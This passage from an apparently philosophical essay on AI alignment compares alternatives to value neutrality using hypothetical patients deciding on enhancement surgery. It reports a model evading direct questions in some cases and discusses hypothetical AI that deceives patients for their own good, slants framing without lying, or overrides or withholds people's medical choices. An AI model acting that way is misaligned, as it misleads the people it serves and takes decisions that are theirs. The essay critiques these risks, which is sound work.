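These figures measure how well the models matched the researchers' choices, not how neutral they were. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and the agreement rate in a small human check was 75%.

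The results for Claude are the most relevant to enhancement. When asked about universal rights, it presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time, although the researchers wanted a direct answer. The designer has to decide which questions call for balance before any of the eight approximations can help Ruth. If an AI treats declining brain surgery as a right, it will simply confirm that she may decline, but if it treats this as a matter of opinion, it will give her the case for and against.

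### Three alternatives to neutrality

A designer who finds these replies unconvincing could stop aiming for neutrality. The table shows what she would have to accept and how Ruth and Omar would fare.

| Alternative | What the designer must accept | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| An openly argued view of the good | She must defend the view and may burden people who reject it | Keeps her refusal if the view favours it or requires her consent | Gets the implant if the view favours it or leaves the choice to him |
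| A fixed minimum, with pluralism above it | She must defend everything in the minimum | Learns the true risk and decides, unless the minimum includes a longer life | Learns the true benefit and decides, unless the minimum includes an unaltered body |
| Honouring refusals without extrapolating | She must let some mistaken refusals stand | Keeps her refusal | Has no protection unless the rule also covers acceptances |

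In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue for a mild version of the first alternative. They want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and they take flourishing to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. This list does not settle the dispute, because health may favour age reversal, while Ruth finds meaning in a life that ends and Omar finds it in one that keeps growing.

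They warn that such a system could become paternalistic if it contained hidden normative assumptions or pushed people towards a narrow set of values. They therefore distinguish guidance a person has authorised from goals others impose on her. In their version, the AI could encourage Ruth to consider treatment only if she had asked for that kind of help. A stricter perfectionist, who defined flourishing as growth without limit, might overrule her.

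Openness has an advantage over a badly designed idealization. Enoch's challenge was that idealizers adjust the conditions to get answers they already prefer. A designer who says openly that longer lives are better gives Ruth a claim she can dispute, instead of telling her that she secretly agrees. But knowing the reason won't help her much if the AI is going to treat her anyway.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should pursue competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values only once it meets that minimum. They reject a purely procedural solution because people with bad values may end up endorsing those values through negotiation.

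Their floor would be good for both Ruth and Omar. Each would hear the true figures, and the choice between a natural arc and limitless growth would be left open, as Kazeev and Phan leave a wide range of value judgements. They also anticipate that an AI that cared only about results would learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. They therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Even an AI that was certain Ruth would love the implant could not lie to get her to accept it.

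The floor has two gaps. Kazeev and Phan allow an AI to choose its framing, its emphasis and the order in which it gives information. It could therefore slant its explanations without saying anything false, so a designer would still need the paired test. The floor also doesn't explicitly require consent to surgery. Lawfulness requires consent only where the law does, and a legislature could change the law. If the designer adds a right to decide about one's own body, she has adopted something very like Patten's starting value. If she adds "a long life" or "an unaltered human body" instead, the floor itself decides the dispute.

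Honouring refusals without extrapolating is the simplest alternative, and it answers Ruth's third objection completely. The AI never constructs her ideal selves, whereas Carlsmith would let her reject them all and Horne would let her choose one to trust. The designer must accept that some people will refuse because of a mistake and suffer for it, but she can reduce their number by having the AI offer everyone the correct figures.

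The rule is unfair if it protects only refusals. The AI could then extrapolate Omar, predict that he would tire of growth, and withhold his implant, without ever questioning Ruth's refusal. A fairer version would also carry out acceptances. It would still need to test whether a person understands the decision and is free from threats. Otherwise, it would honour the refusal of someone too confused to know what the AI had offered. It would also offer little to Nadia, who has made no decision and might be glad to hear what a better-informed version of herself would choose.
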